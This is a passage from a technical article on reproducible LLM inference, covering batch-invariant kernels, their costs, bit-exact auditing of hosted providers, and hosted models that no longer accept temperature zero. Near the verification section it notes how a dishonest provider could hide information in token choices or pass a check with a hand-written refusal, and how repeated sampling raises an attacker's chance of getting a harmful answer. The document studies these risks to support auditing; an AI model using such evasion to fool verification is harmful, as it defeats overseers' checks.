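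Detent, a system from Xin and colleagues, controls how the server chooses its kernels. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, but the server switches between them, or changes their settings, depending on the batch. Detent analyses the code that makes these choices, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch can influence those choices, and replaces those values with constants. For Llama-3.1-70B it needed six constants, three for attention and three for adding results across GPUs. Detent then tunes the constants for the traffic the operator expects.

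Xin and colleagues also measured how much variation this prevents by giving Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school maths problems under three levels of load. On standard SGLang, the text changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33. With SGLang's deterministic mode, nothing changed. Detent's text didn't change with the load either, but it could change with the constants, because constants tuned for light traffic grouped the additions differently from constants tuned for heavy traffic. An operator who retunes Detent therefore has to keep the old constants to regenerate old outputs. Detent's accuracy differed from the deterministic mode's by at most about half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

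Some model developers now write batch-invariant kernels themselves. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two attention kernels that differ in speed but add numbers in the same order, so a text gets the same result from either. Suppose a GPU has 114 processors and 120 texts to continue. If each processor handles one text at a time, the first 114 texts keep the GPU full, but the last 6 leave 108 processors idle. DeepSeek uses one kernel for the first 114 and, for the last 6, the other, which spreads each text over several processors.

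For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's standard library with its own DeepGEMM and mostly stopped splitting sums. According to the report, batch-invariant attention adds negligible overhead, and matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual split method in most major scenarios, but the report gives no figures for either. It also presents the kernels as a way to make training reproducible and keep training and inference consistent. This is not a promise that customers of DeepSeek's hosted service will get identical output.

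### Splitting a model over a different number of GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs, each holding a slice of every layer. In some layers, each GPU computes different numbers, and the slicing doesn't affect the result. In others, each GPU computes part of the same sum, and the GPUs add their parts. One GPU might add eight numbers from left to right, while two GPUs would add four each and combine the totals. Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes how the numbers are grouped, even if the batch doesn't affect the grouping.

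Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, always add in pairs:

$$((a_1+a_2)+(a_3+a_4))+((a_5+a_6)+(a_7+a_8))$$

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can compute half each, and four can compute one pair each. The GPUs then combine their results in the order set by the brackets, so the grouping never changes.

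The team ran competition maths problems through Qwen3-8B, using random sampling with a fixed seed, in 12 set-ups that combined one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Standard software produced an average of 12 different outputs per problem, and Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels reduced this to 7.87. When the team also used the paired additions, each problem produced the same output in all 12 set-ups.

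Batch-invariant kernels alone made results independent of batch size on one or two GPUs, but not on four or eight. This explains the figure of 7.87, since one output for each of the two smaller GPU counts and up to three for each of the two larger ones makes at most eight. The serving programs have since dealt with this problem. Xin and colleagues found the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang batch-invariant on four GPUs.

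Batch invariance and paired additions together made Qwen3-8B 22% to 63% slower than standard inference on four NVIDIA H20 GPUs. Batch invariance alone accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this. The slowdown may be worthwhile for a company that expects to move its model from a two-GPU server to one with four GPUs of the same type and still wants to regenerate earlier decisions.

### EigenAI's bit-exact service

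EigenAI sells reproducible model output to customers who don't want to run a model themselves. EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview* guarantees that a customer who repeats a request with the same prompt, seed and parameters will receive the same output bit for bit. The service computes the output again each time instead of returning a stored copy. EigenCloud lists two supported models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B.

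*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that uses kernels that add in a fixed order and runs each request on a specified type of GPU, with specified versions of the driver and other software. Faulty memory still caused some outputs to vary until the team turned on error correction. Each response comes with a signed record that an outside checker can use to recompute it.

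In the team's main test, two separate H100 machines processed 1,000 prompts. Their logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. They also matched when the team changed the batch size by 20% in either direction or used a different number of GPUs. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100.

These tests support the basic guarantee, but they are less demanding than real traffic can be. The number of requests on a busy server can change by far more than 20%, and kernels tend to switch methods only when the batch size crosses certain thresholds. The paper also doesn't describe how the model was divided between GPUs. If each GPU held complete layers, no sum was split between GPUs, and the outputs would have matched without any special method.

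EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* advertises an overhead of under 2%. The paper reports a 1.8% increase in latency for batches of eight requests, compared with NVIDIA's standard matrix library. EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models. The paper does not compare EigenAI's speed with vLLM's or SGLang's, so a buyer can't conclude that it is nearly as fast as an ordinary vLLM server.

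### Why the published costs differ

When SGLang's deterministic mode came out, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. It compared this favourably with the 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's post, although the lab had measured its kernels in vLLM, not SGLang. Later measurements range from almost no slowdown to a tenfold increase in latency.

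| System | Model and hardware | Baseline | Cost | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGLang's mode, 2025 version | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | Standard SGLang | 24–36% fewer tokens per second | Gond and colleagues |
| SGLang's mode, 2026 version | Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | Standard SGLang | 39–49% higher median latency | Xin and colleagues |
| SGLang's mode, 2026 version | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Standard SGLang | 1.59–6.34 times the latency per token | Xin and colleagues |
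| vLLM's mode, version 0.26.0 | Same as above | Standard vLLM | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per token | Xin and colleagues |
| vLLM's mode, version 0.25.0 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | Standard vLLM | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second | Zhao and colleagues |
| Detent | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Standard vLLM or SGLang | 1.01–1.22 times the latency per token | Xin and colleagues |
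| Paired additions with batch invariance | Qwen3-8B, four H20s | Standard inference | 22–63% higher latency | Zhang and colleagues |
| EigenAI | H100, batches of eight | NVIDIA's standard library | 1.8% higher latency | Alves and colleagues |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of measure. If a server generates half as many tokens per second, a fixed set of requests takes twice as long. But if requests keep arriving faster than the server can handle them, a queue builds up and the wait keeps growing. This happened in the runs where the deterministic modes fell furthest behind Detent. When Xin and colleagues repeated two of the comparisons at loads that each system could handle, the deterministic modes still had 2.0 to 2.3 times Detent's latency.

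The slowdown can also be severe even when the queue doesn't keep growing. Zhao and colleagues sent 300 requests to Qwen3-235B-A22B, with at most 256 running at once. Standard vLLM finished in 37 seconds, and its deterministic mode took 124. Suzuki's increase was only 18%, on a smaller model with eight senders. An operator can only find out which figure is closer by testing the intended model at the expected load.

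### Which changes each system withstands

A software update can bring in new kernels that add numbers in a different order. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in kernel version from CoRun's guarantee, and Qin and colleagues exclude changes in compiler version from Vosti's. To regenerate an output a year later, an operator therefore has to keep the whole software environment as well as the same type of GPU.

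In the table, "yes" means the output stays the same when only that condition changes, and "no" means the system's developers exclude the change or found that it altered the output.

| System | Other requests in the batch | Number of GPUs | Type of GPU | Software version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM's deterministic mode | Yes for Llama 3.1 8B, but not Gemma 3 4B | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
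| SGLang's deterministic mode | Yes for Llama 3.1 8B, but not Gemma 3 4B | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Vosti | Yes, with a proof | Not promised | No | No |
| LLM-42 | Yes, for requests marked deterministic | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| CoRun | Yes | No | No | No |
| Detent | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Yes | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
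| Paired additions with batch invariance | Yes | Yes, for 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Not promised | Not promised |
| EigenAI | Yes, for batch sizes within 20% | Yes, in the company's test | No | No |

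## Recomputing a provider's output bit for bit

A provider can keep its fastest kernels and still let an auditor reproduce an output exactly, as long as it records how it computed that output. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this case in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (June 2026). Cankaya argues that ordinary inference is already deterministic and looks random only because nobody records the conditions it depends on, such as the batch size.

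Cankaya wrote the paper with international AI agreements in mind. An inspector would pick some of the computations a data centre had reported, repeat them and check that the results matched. An auditor could check a commercial provider in the same way.

### Unrecorded conditions and true randomness

The online shop's refund request may get different logits at noon and at night, but it will produce the noon logits again if it runs in the same kind of batch, on the same hardware and software, as at noon. An auditor who knows these conditions can reproduce the logits.

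Records don't help if a kernel uses atomic additions, whose order varies from run to run. Cankaya found these only in some kernels for compressed models. To save memory, providers often store a model's weights as small integers and convert them back to fractions during the calculation. Cankaya compressed Qwen3 8B with a method called GPTQ and ran it in vLLM. Repeated runs matched exactly with a kernel called Marlin, but when Marlin was switched off, vLLM used an older kernel with atomic additions and the log-probabilities changed from run to run. Kimi-K2-Thinking also varied, which Cankaya traced to the conversion of its 4-bit integers. An auditor therefore needs to know which kernel the provider used as well as how it compressed the model.

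### Tests on unmodified software

Cankaya tested vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, two common programs for running models, on rented NVIDIA GPUs without using deterministic settings. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. When comparing generation under different conditions, Cankaya made every run continue with the same tokens, so that one changed token couldn't alter the ones after it. Cankaya compared log-probabilities and, in Transformers, some of the model's internal values.

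Except with the kernels that use atomic additions, repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU type, software, weight format, number of GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Results from A100s rented from two companies also matched.

Different GPU products can give identical results. Cankaya had Qwen2.5-7B process a 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven GPU products. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 gave identical results, so an auditor may be able to check an H100's output on an H200. The A40 and A100 gave different results, even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation.

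Some software updates also made no difference, such as moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, on an A100. But moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the numbers inside the model by 1% to 5%.

Batch size affected prompt reading and reply generation differently. When a model reads prompts, the number of rows in its matrices is the batch size times the prompt length. Two 100-token prompts make 200 rows and eight make 800, and the software may choose different kernels for the two cases. A single 5,000-token prompt has enough rows to keep the GPU busy, so adding requests no longer changes the choice. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the results once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

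During generation, each request adds only one row per step, so the batch size still affects which kernel runs. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but such matches became rarer as the text grew longer. The shop therefore can't make its replies reproducible by putting a long policy document in the prompt.

The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the results. An auditor can therefore protect other customers' privacy by filling the rest of the batch with dummy text instead of their messages. The dummy text may need to be the right length, because Qin and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3 showed that one customer's long request can change the rounding in another's short one.

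### What the provider has to record

Cankaya lists five things that an auditor needs to know:

1. The exact model of GPU.
2. The exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that the provider used.
3. How the provider divided the model among GPUs, separately for reading prompts and generating replies.
4. The versions of all relevant software, and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at every step.

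The first four rarely change, so a provider could record them once for each deployment. The batch size adds one number per step, or about 60 numbers for a 60-token refund recommendation. A provider with batch-invariant kernels can leave out the batch size.

The list covers only the arithmetic. An auditor also needs the temperature, seed and other sampling settings. If the server processes some prompts in the same step as it generates replies to others, the log must record whether the server was processing each request's prompt or generating its reply, and how long each request was.

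Other experiments suggest two more items: how much cached work the server reused, and the limit on how many prompt tokens it processes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reusing cached work could change most of a compressed model's outputs. The token limit changed some of Suzuki's outputs even with batch invariance on.

The auditor also needs a record of the original computation to compare with the new one. The text alone is a weak test because it can match even when the logits differ, but storing every number inside the model would take far too much space. Cankaya suggests storing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the model's internal numbers at the last layer and last token. These numbers depend on the whole computation before them, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the auditor has repeated that computation exactly.

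### Imitating a GPU in software

An auditor may not have the right GPU, and different GPUs can return different results for the same calculation. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiply 65,504, 1, −65,504 and 1 by 1, 0.001, 1 and 0.001 respectively and add the products. The exact answer is 0.002. An A100's matrix units return 0.0020, but an L40S's return 0.

NVIDIA doesn't fully document how these units add and round, so Badash and colleagues worked it out from tests. In one, they gave the GPU a few very large numbers that cancel out and some very small ones. The small numbers remain in the result if the GPU adds the large ones together first, but a small number added to a large one before they cancel is lost to rounding. By trying every possible group, the team recovered the order of addition. Their program, running on an ordinary processor (CPU), then exactly reproduced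 the results of multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on three generations of NVIDIA GPU.

Cankaya built an emulator that also covers a language model's operations other than matrix multiplication. For example, GPUs approximate exponentials and square roots with special circuits, so Cankaya recorded the circuits' results in tables. The table for one function covers every possible 32-bit input and takes four gigabytes. The emulator also copies the order in which each kernel adds numbers.

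Cankaya tested it on Qwen3-4B. Each layer of this model consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and the feed-forward block processes every token separately. For the feed-forward block, every intermediate number matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For an attention block reading 4,000 tokens on an A100, all of the roughly 71 million numbers matched.

For these results, the GPUs ran kernels from CUTLASS, an open-source NVIDIA library. Standard PyTorch programs use NVIDIA's proprietary cuBLAS, which picks a kernel based on the shape of the matrices. After Cankaya catalogued which kernels it picks, the emulator matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S at all four text lengths tested. On the H100, it matched at 250 tokens and above. At 100 tokens, cuBLAS used a kernel Cankaya hadn't decoded, and 37.9% of the numbers in one multiplication differed.

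This is still far from checking a commercial model on a CPU. Cankaya emulated the whole of Qwen3-4B only for an A100, with texts of 32 and 250 tokens. Qwen3-4B is also dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token, whereas most leading models use only some. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no operation the emulator lacked, but hasn't emulated any model of this kind. The emulator also covers only NVIDIA GPUs. For now, an auditor of a large hosted model would need GPUs that do the same arithmetic as the provider's.

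An auditor with a different type of GPU and no emulator can still detect some false claims about a provider's settings. Cankaya measured how far results moved when the stated settings were wrong, and divided this by the normal difference between results from an A100 and an H100. A wrong compression format gave a ratio of 21 to 27, and a wrong attention method gave 5 to 10.5. A wrong batch size or number of GPUs gave a ratio of about 1, so an auditor could not distinguish it from the change of hardware.

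The auditor must also repeat the generation step by step. Feeding the finished reply through the model in a single pass is faster but rounds differently, and Cankaya couldn't detect a wrong batch size that way even on the same type of GPU.

### How many outputs to check

An auditor who wants to know whether a provider's records are generally honest can check a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

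$$P = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose one record in a thousand is false, so *p* = 0.001, and the auditor checks 3,200. Each check has a 99.9% chance of missing, and the chance that all of them miss is 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 4%, so the auditor has about a 96% chance of finding a false record. This is true whether the provider has a million records or a billion, so the auditor doesn't need to check more records as the provider grows.

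The formula assumes that the checks are independent. Cankaya gets 3,200 checks from 50 batches of 64 requests each. If a provider falsified whole batches, checking all 64 requests in a batch would reveal no more than checking one, so the auditor would in effect have made only 50 checks. If one batch in a thousand were false, the chance of finding one would be 4.9%. Auditors should therefore draw requests from many different batches.

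Checking a random sample also reveals little about any particular decision. If exactly one of a million records is false, checking 3,200 at random has a 0.32% chance of finding it. A customer who disputes a refund needs the auditor to recompute that refund.

Cankaya estimates the computation needed for 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The bare arithmetic would take about three modern server CPUs a full day. Imitating a GPU's order of addition would take at least ten times as much CPU time. These are calculations, not timings of the emulator, but they suggest that even a fairly slow emulator could be practical for spot checks.

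### Accepting small differences

*DiFR* takes a statistical approach to the same problem. The auditor accepts small numerical differences and looks for patterns too large for rounding to explain. The auditor therefore doesn't need the provider's batch sizes or exact hardware, but does need the model's weights and, at temperatures above zero, the seed.

The method uses the way vLLM and many other programs pick random tokens. For each token *i*, the program draws a random number *g<sub>i</sub>* from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature *T* and adds it to the logit *y<sub>i</sub>*. It then takes the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The auditor feeds the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model, draws the same random numbers and finds the token *a* with the highest total. If the provider returned token *b*, its score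 is

$$\delta = (y_a + T g_a) - (y_b + T g_b).$$

In the refund example, "approve" had a logit of 2 and "refuse" a logit of 1. If the temperature is 1 and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9, the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the auditor expects "approve". A provider that returned "approve" scores 0, and one that returned "refuse" scores 0.4. The auditor caps very large scores, averages all the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

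The team tested three models with 2,000 prompts each. The table shows results for the hardest of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from both A100s and H200s. Each figure is the probability that a set of tokens from a misconfigured provider scores worse than an equally large set from an honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Cache compressed to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
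| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A customer who suspects a provider of secretly compressing its model could therefore find out from a few pages of text. The small change in temperature was much harder to detect. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the method did no better than chance, even with 10,000 tokens, but it detected the change within a few thousand tokens when the auditor and provider used the same type of GPU and software.

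The average score also missed a simulated bug on this model that chose 1% of tokens at random from the two most likely candidates. A version that counted only the largest gaps detected the bug within 10,000 tokens. *DiFR* therefore recommends running several such scores side by side.

The team also tried the method on five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's scores were close to those of an uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A customer can therefore conclude from a high score that something differs from the reference, but not that the provider is serving a worse model.

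For an auditor with one disputed decision, the main weakness is that a provider can pass with the wrong token. Suppose the auditor's copy of the model, at temperature zero, gives "approve" a logit of 1.501 and "refuse" 1.500. A provider that returned "refuse" would score 0.001, well within the normal range of rounding, so the check would accept either decision. An exact recomputation would show which one the model made. Even with its weights compressed to 4 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B chose the expected token 93% of the time, so a single short reply from a compressed model can look normal. The tolerance also lets a dishonest provider hide some information in its choice of tokens.

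A second version of the method needs far less text. The provider sends a compressed summary of the model's internal numbers with each reply, and two tokens are then enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the summary shows only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could write a refusal by hand, run it through the proper model and send a valid summary.

The team didn't test either version with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

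*IMMACULATE* (2026) also accepts small differences, on the grounds that exact reproduction is infeasible. The provider commits in advance to a particular full-precision model and later gives a cryptographic proof that its logits stayed close enough to that model's. Cankaya's tests contradict that premise, at least for servers that record their conditions and avoid atomic additions. But such a proof could still help customers of closed models, who don't have the weights.

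### What a customer can ask for

A customer who wants exact recomputation could ask the provider to log Cankaya's five items, the sampling settings and whether it used cached work, and to store a hash of the final internal numbers. The provider would also have to keep the old weights, software and suitable GPUs for as long as an auditor might need them. If the weights are secret, the customer could ask for the right to have an independent auditor watch the provider rerun a request.

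EigenAI, the bit-exact service described earlier, already offers much of this. According to Alves and colleagues, each response includes the GPU type, the driver version, the seed and a digest that identifies the software package. The signed receipt adds the model's identifier and hashes of the request and output. An auditor can set up the same components again because EigenAI names them, which OpenAI's system fingerprint does not.

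The listed fields don't include the batch size or the way the model is split among GPUs. The company says neither affects its results. EigenCloud's documentation describes a service that runs each request alone, while the paper reports tests with batches of eight. Customers should ask whether the service they are buying batches requests.

Outside checks of EigenAI also depend on software that the company has promised to publish. According to the documentation, anyone with H100s will then be able to rerun a request and compare the output bit for bit, and an interface for independent checkers will follow.

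Customers of other providers may eventually be able to ask for a standard signed record of each request. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet specification from July, describes a record that contains the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and evidence about the secure hardware that processed the request. Such a record could show which model handled the shop's refund request, but an auditor would still need the batch sizes and the other conditions to recompute the recommendation exactly.

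## Hosted models that no longer accept temperature zero

Many leading hosted models no longer let customers choose temperature zero. Anthropic's recent models return an error if a request sets it, several Google models ignore the setting, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models allow it only in some versions and only with reasoning switched off. Where customers can't set the temperature, the model samples at random, so a repeated request can return different text even if the provider's arithmetic is identical to the bit each time.

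### OpenAI's seed and system fingerprint

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (November 2023) introduced a seed setting for two models and the system fingerprint, a label for the configuration behind each response. OpenAI expected its infrastructure settings to change a few times a year. It said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, request and fingerprint all matched.

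OpenAI's own demonstration was less encouraging. OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, at temperature 0.7 and without a seed, and got five different texts. Five more runs at temperature zero with a seed of 123 produced four different texts, all with the same fingerprint. The second set was more alike, which OpenAI credited to the seed. But OpenAI had also lowered the temperature, and a seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so the lower temperature is the more likely cause.

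Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, tested the effect of the seed alone in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, keeping the temperature at 0.7. Without a seed, GPT-4o began three different stories about the origin of the universe. With a seed of 42, two of three stories matched for their full 50 tokens, and the third diverged in its third sentence. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that requests allowing longer outputs generally vary more. An auditor can't assume that a matching fingerprint means the conditions were the same, because the fingerprint doesn't cover batch size, for example.

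OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for its older interface, marks the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, which usually means they still work but may be removed. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects, and a developer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* points out that Responses has no seed setting.

Another developer in the thread suggests setting top-p to 0.000001. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p, so a value this small leaves only the most likely token. This amounts to greedy decoding, but it works only on models that still accept top-p.

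### Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards

With Claude 4.5, Anthropic told customers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to 16 April 2026, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on how many tokens the model can sample from) to anything but the default. Later Opus models and Claude Sonnet 5 do the same. From version 1.0, Anthropic's Python library no longer defines these settings, so code that passes them fails before it sends a request.

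Anthropic correctly reminds customers who used temperature zero for determinism that it "never guaranteed identical outputs", but they have still lost a useful degree of consistency. In the refund example, the model would approve the refund practically every time under greedy decoding, but it refuses 27% of the time at temperature 1.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has the same restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to omit all three settings. Customers also can't switch off thinking, Anthropic's term for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Opus 5 let them do so at all but the two highest effort levels, but Opus 5.5 doesn't, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Every answer from these newer models can therefore depend on randomly sampled reasoning. Customers can request a summary of the reasoning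 but not the full text, so an auditor with two conflicting recommendations may be unable to see where the reasoning diverged.

Customers can still choose an effort level, which controls how much the model thinks. They need to log it, because the default is high on Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 but medium on Opus 5.5. If a request doesn't set the effort level, switching models can change both the model and the effort.

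Longer conversations are harder to rerun. To continue one, a customer sends back the earlier messages and coded blocks containing the model's earlier reasoning. Blocks from Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If an outside auditor replays the conversation from an unlinked account, the API drops the blocks and the request still succeeds, but the model answers without its earlier reasoning.

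An auditor may also want to change an earlier message, for example to see what the model would have recommended if the parcel had arrived a week later. Such a request returns an error by default if it still includes the original thinking blocks. The auditor can remove the blocks, but then the delivery date is no longer the only difference between the replay and the original.

### GPT-6 and Gemini, model by model

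According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, so customers can't set a temperature for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it. The guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The shop could therefore run GPT-6 Luna at temperature zero, but the model would have to decide without reasoning first. That might be good enough if ordinary code has already counted the days since delivery.

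Customers who leave reasoning on also lose log-probabilities. Without them, the shop can't see how close "refuse" came to "approve", and an auditor can't detect numerical changes too small to alter the text.

Google's models mostly accept a temperature setting but ignore it. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* both state that the model ignores custom values. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

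The standard Gemini 3.5 Flash was more permissive. The sample code in Google's *Content generation parameters* sets its temperature to zero and its seed to 5. In the forum thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a user reports that Google no longer wants customers to change the temperature but the API still lets them. This is little help now, because Google deprecated the model on 8 October 2026 in favour of 3.6 Flash.

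| Model | Request for temperature zero |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.2 | Returns an error |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Allowed only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (deprecated) | Accepted but discouraged |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash | Ignored |

Google has also warned that "future model generations" will return an error for these settings, according to EvoLink, a company that sells access to models. Gemini 4 may be the first such generation, so anyone who plans to use it should send a test request instead of assuming it handles temperature as the Flash models do.

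For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google suggests controlling determinism with the thinking level and a response schema. Neither replaces temperature zero, because the model still samples tokens at random. The thinking level changes how much the model reasons, and the schema restricts the form of the answer.

Google also redirects requests for some retired models. Since 8 October, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, and from 15 December requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. If the shop runs a refund request on Argon in November and reruns it in January, it will get Carbon's recommendation without an error message.

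### How a requested zero gets lost

Many companies reach models through a client library or a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Either can change a request's settings before they reach the model.

Some of the resulting failures are easy to notice. When Opus 4.7 came out, the coding tool Cursor kept sending a temperature to the version hosted by Amazon, and users reported the resulting error in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. Older versions of the gateway LiteLLM had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. They recognised OpenAI's reasoning models by names beginning with "gpt-5", so they forwarded the temperature to Astra and OpenAI rejected the request.

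Other failures are silent. OpenRouter, another gateway, ignores the temperature in requests for Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same behaviour for Sonnet 5. Anthropic would have returned an error, but OpenRouter returns an ordinary reply. If the shop logs only the settings its own software sent, the log will show temperature zero for a recommendation that the model sampled at random.

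Client libraries can also drop a zero by treating it as a missing value. According to the README of go-openai, a community library for the Go programming language, the library left a temperature of zero out of the request, and OpenAI then applied its default of 1. The README suggests sending the smallest positive number that Go can represent instead. OpenRouter's *Parameters* also gives a default of 1.0, so a zero lost on the way to OpenRouter would have the same result. The shop's model would then refuse this refund 27% of the time instead of always approving it.

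An update to a library can have a similar effect. TanStack moved the temperature to a different place in the requests that its TypeScript library builds. Code that still sets it in the old place fails the type checker, but if a team skips this check, the program can still run and the setting has no effect.

A gateway can also start to apply a setting that it used to ignore. Before 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of the two ways of setting effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models, but it now passes that setting on. If the shop reruns a request from May with the same code, the model may reason for more or less time than it did originally.

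If a model supports temperature zero, the shop can test whether the setting reaches it by asking 20 times for a random four-digit number, with reasoning off. With greedy decoding, numerical noise might produce two or three different numbers, but 20 different ones would mean that the setting had not reached the model. The shop should also log the request the gateway sent to the provider, if the gateway makes it available.

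### Repetition and accuracy

Greedy decoding may be a poor choice for reasoning models even where it is available, because it can trap them in loops. Suppose a model is repeating a line of reasoning, and after each pass it assigns a 90% probability to repeating it and 10% to moving on. Greedy decoding always takes the likelier option, so the model repeats the line until it reaches the length limit. With sampling, the chance that the model is still stuck after 20 passes is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. In practice, a loop can also reinforce itself, since each repetition gives the model another example to copy.

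Developers of open-weight reasoning models have given repetition as a reason to avoid temperature zero. Alibaba's model card for Qwen3 (2025) recommends a temperature of 0.6 in thinking mode and advises against greedy decoding, which can make answers worse and cause endless repetition. DeepSeek also used 0.6 to test its R1 model, according to its 2025 report, after greedy decoding led to more repetition and to large differences between versions of the model. Both developers were describing their own models from early 2025, and newer models may repeat themselves less.

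For models that answer without long reasoning, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that greedy decoding beat the average sampled answer on most of the benchmarks they tried. The shop's refund decision is short and has one correct answer, so sampling offers little benefit if the model doesn't reason first. Greedy decoding can do more harm when a model reasons for thousands of tokens before answering.

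Greedy decoding also makes a reasoning model's accuracy look more certain than it is. Someone testing on only one of Yuan and colleagues' hardware set-ups would have seen a single score, without learning how much scores varied between set-ups. Instead of using greedy decoding, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and averaged the results.

### What a single answer hides

Greedy decoding outputs "approve" whether its probability is 51% or 99.9%. The difference matters to an auditor because at 51%, a slightly different wording of the customer's message might reverse the decision.

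This supports Joshi and colleagues' case against making identical output the default goal. If the shop samples its recommendation ten times at temperature 1, it has a 96% chance of seeing at least one refusal. With 100 samples it can estimate the refusal rate to within about 9 percentage points. It can then look for the cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the policy.

The problem is more serious when testers check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. If the model complies 1% of the time, a tester who asks once will probably see a refusal, but an attacker who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Testers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 cannot choose greedy decoding, so a single run gives them neither a fixed answer nor an estimate of how often the answer would differ.

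If a model gives its decision immediately, log-probabilities from a single run could reveal the alternatives, such as "refuse" at 27%. But a model that has just reasoned its way to approval will usually give "approve" a probability of nearly 100%, which doesn't measure how often it would have reasoned its way to a refusal.

In production, though, the shop has good reason to prefer greedy decoding. Two customers with identical cases should get the same decision, and the shop can't justify refusing one of them because of a random number. It can use greedy decoding for live decisions and sampling for tests, as long as the model allows both.

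### Seeds, repeated tests and votes

Sampling with recorded seeds can make outputs reproducible while still showing the alternatives. The shop could run each test case with seeds 1 to 100. It would see about 27 refusals, and an engineer studying the refusal from seed 17 could regenerate it exactly.

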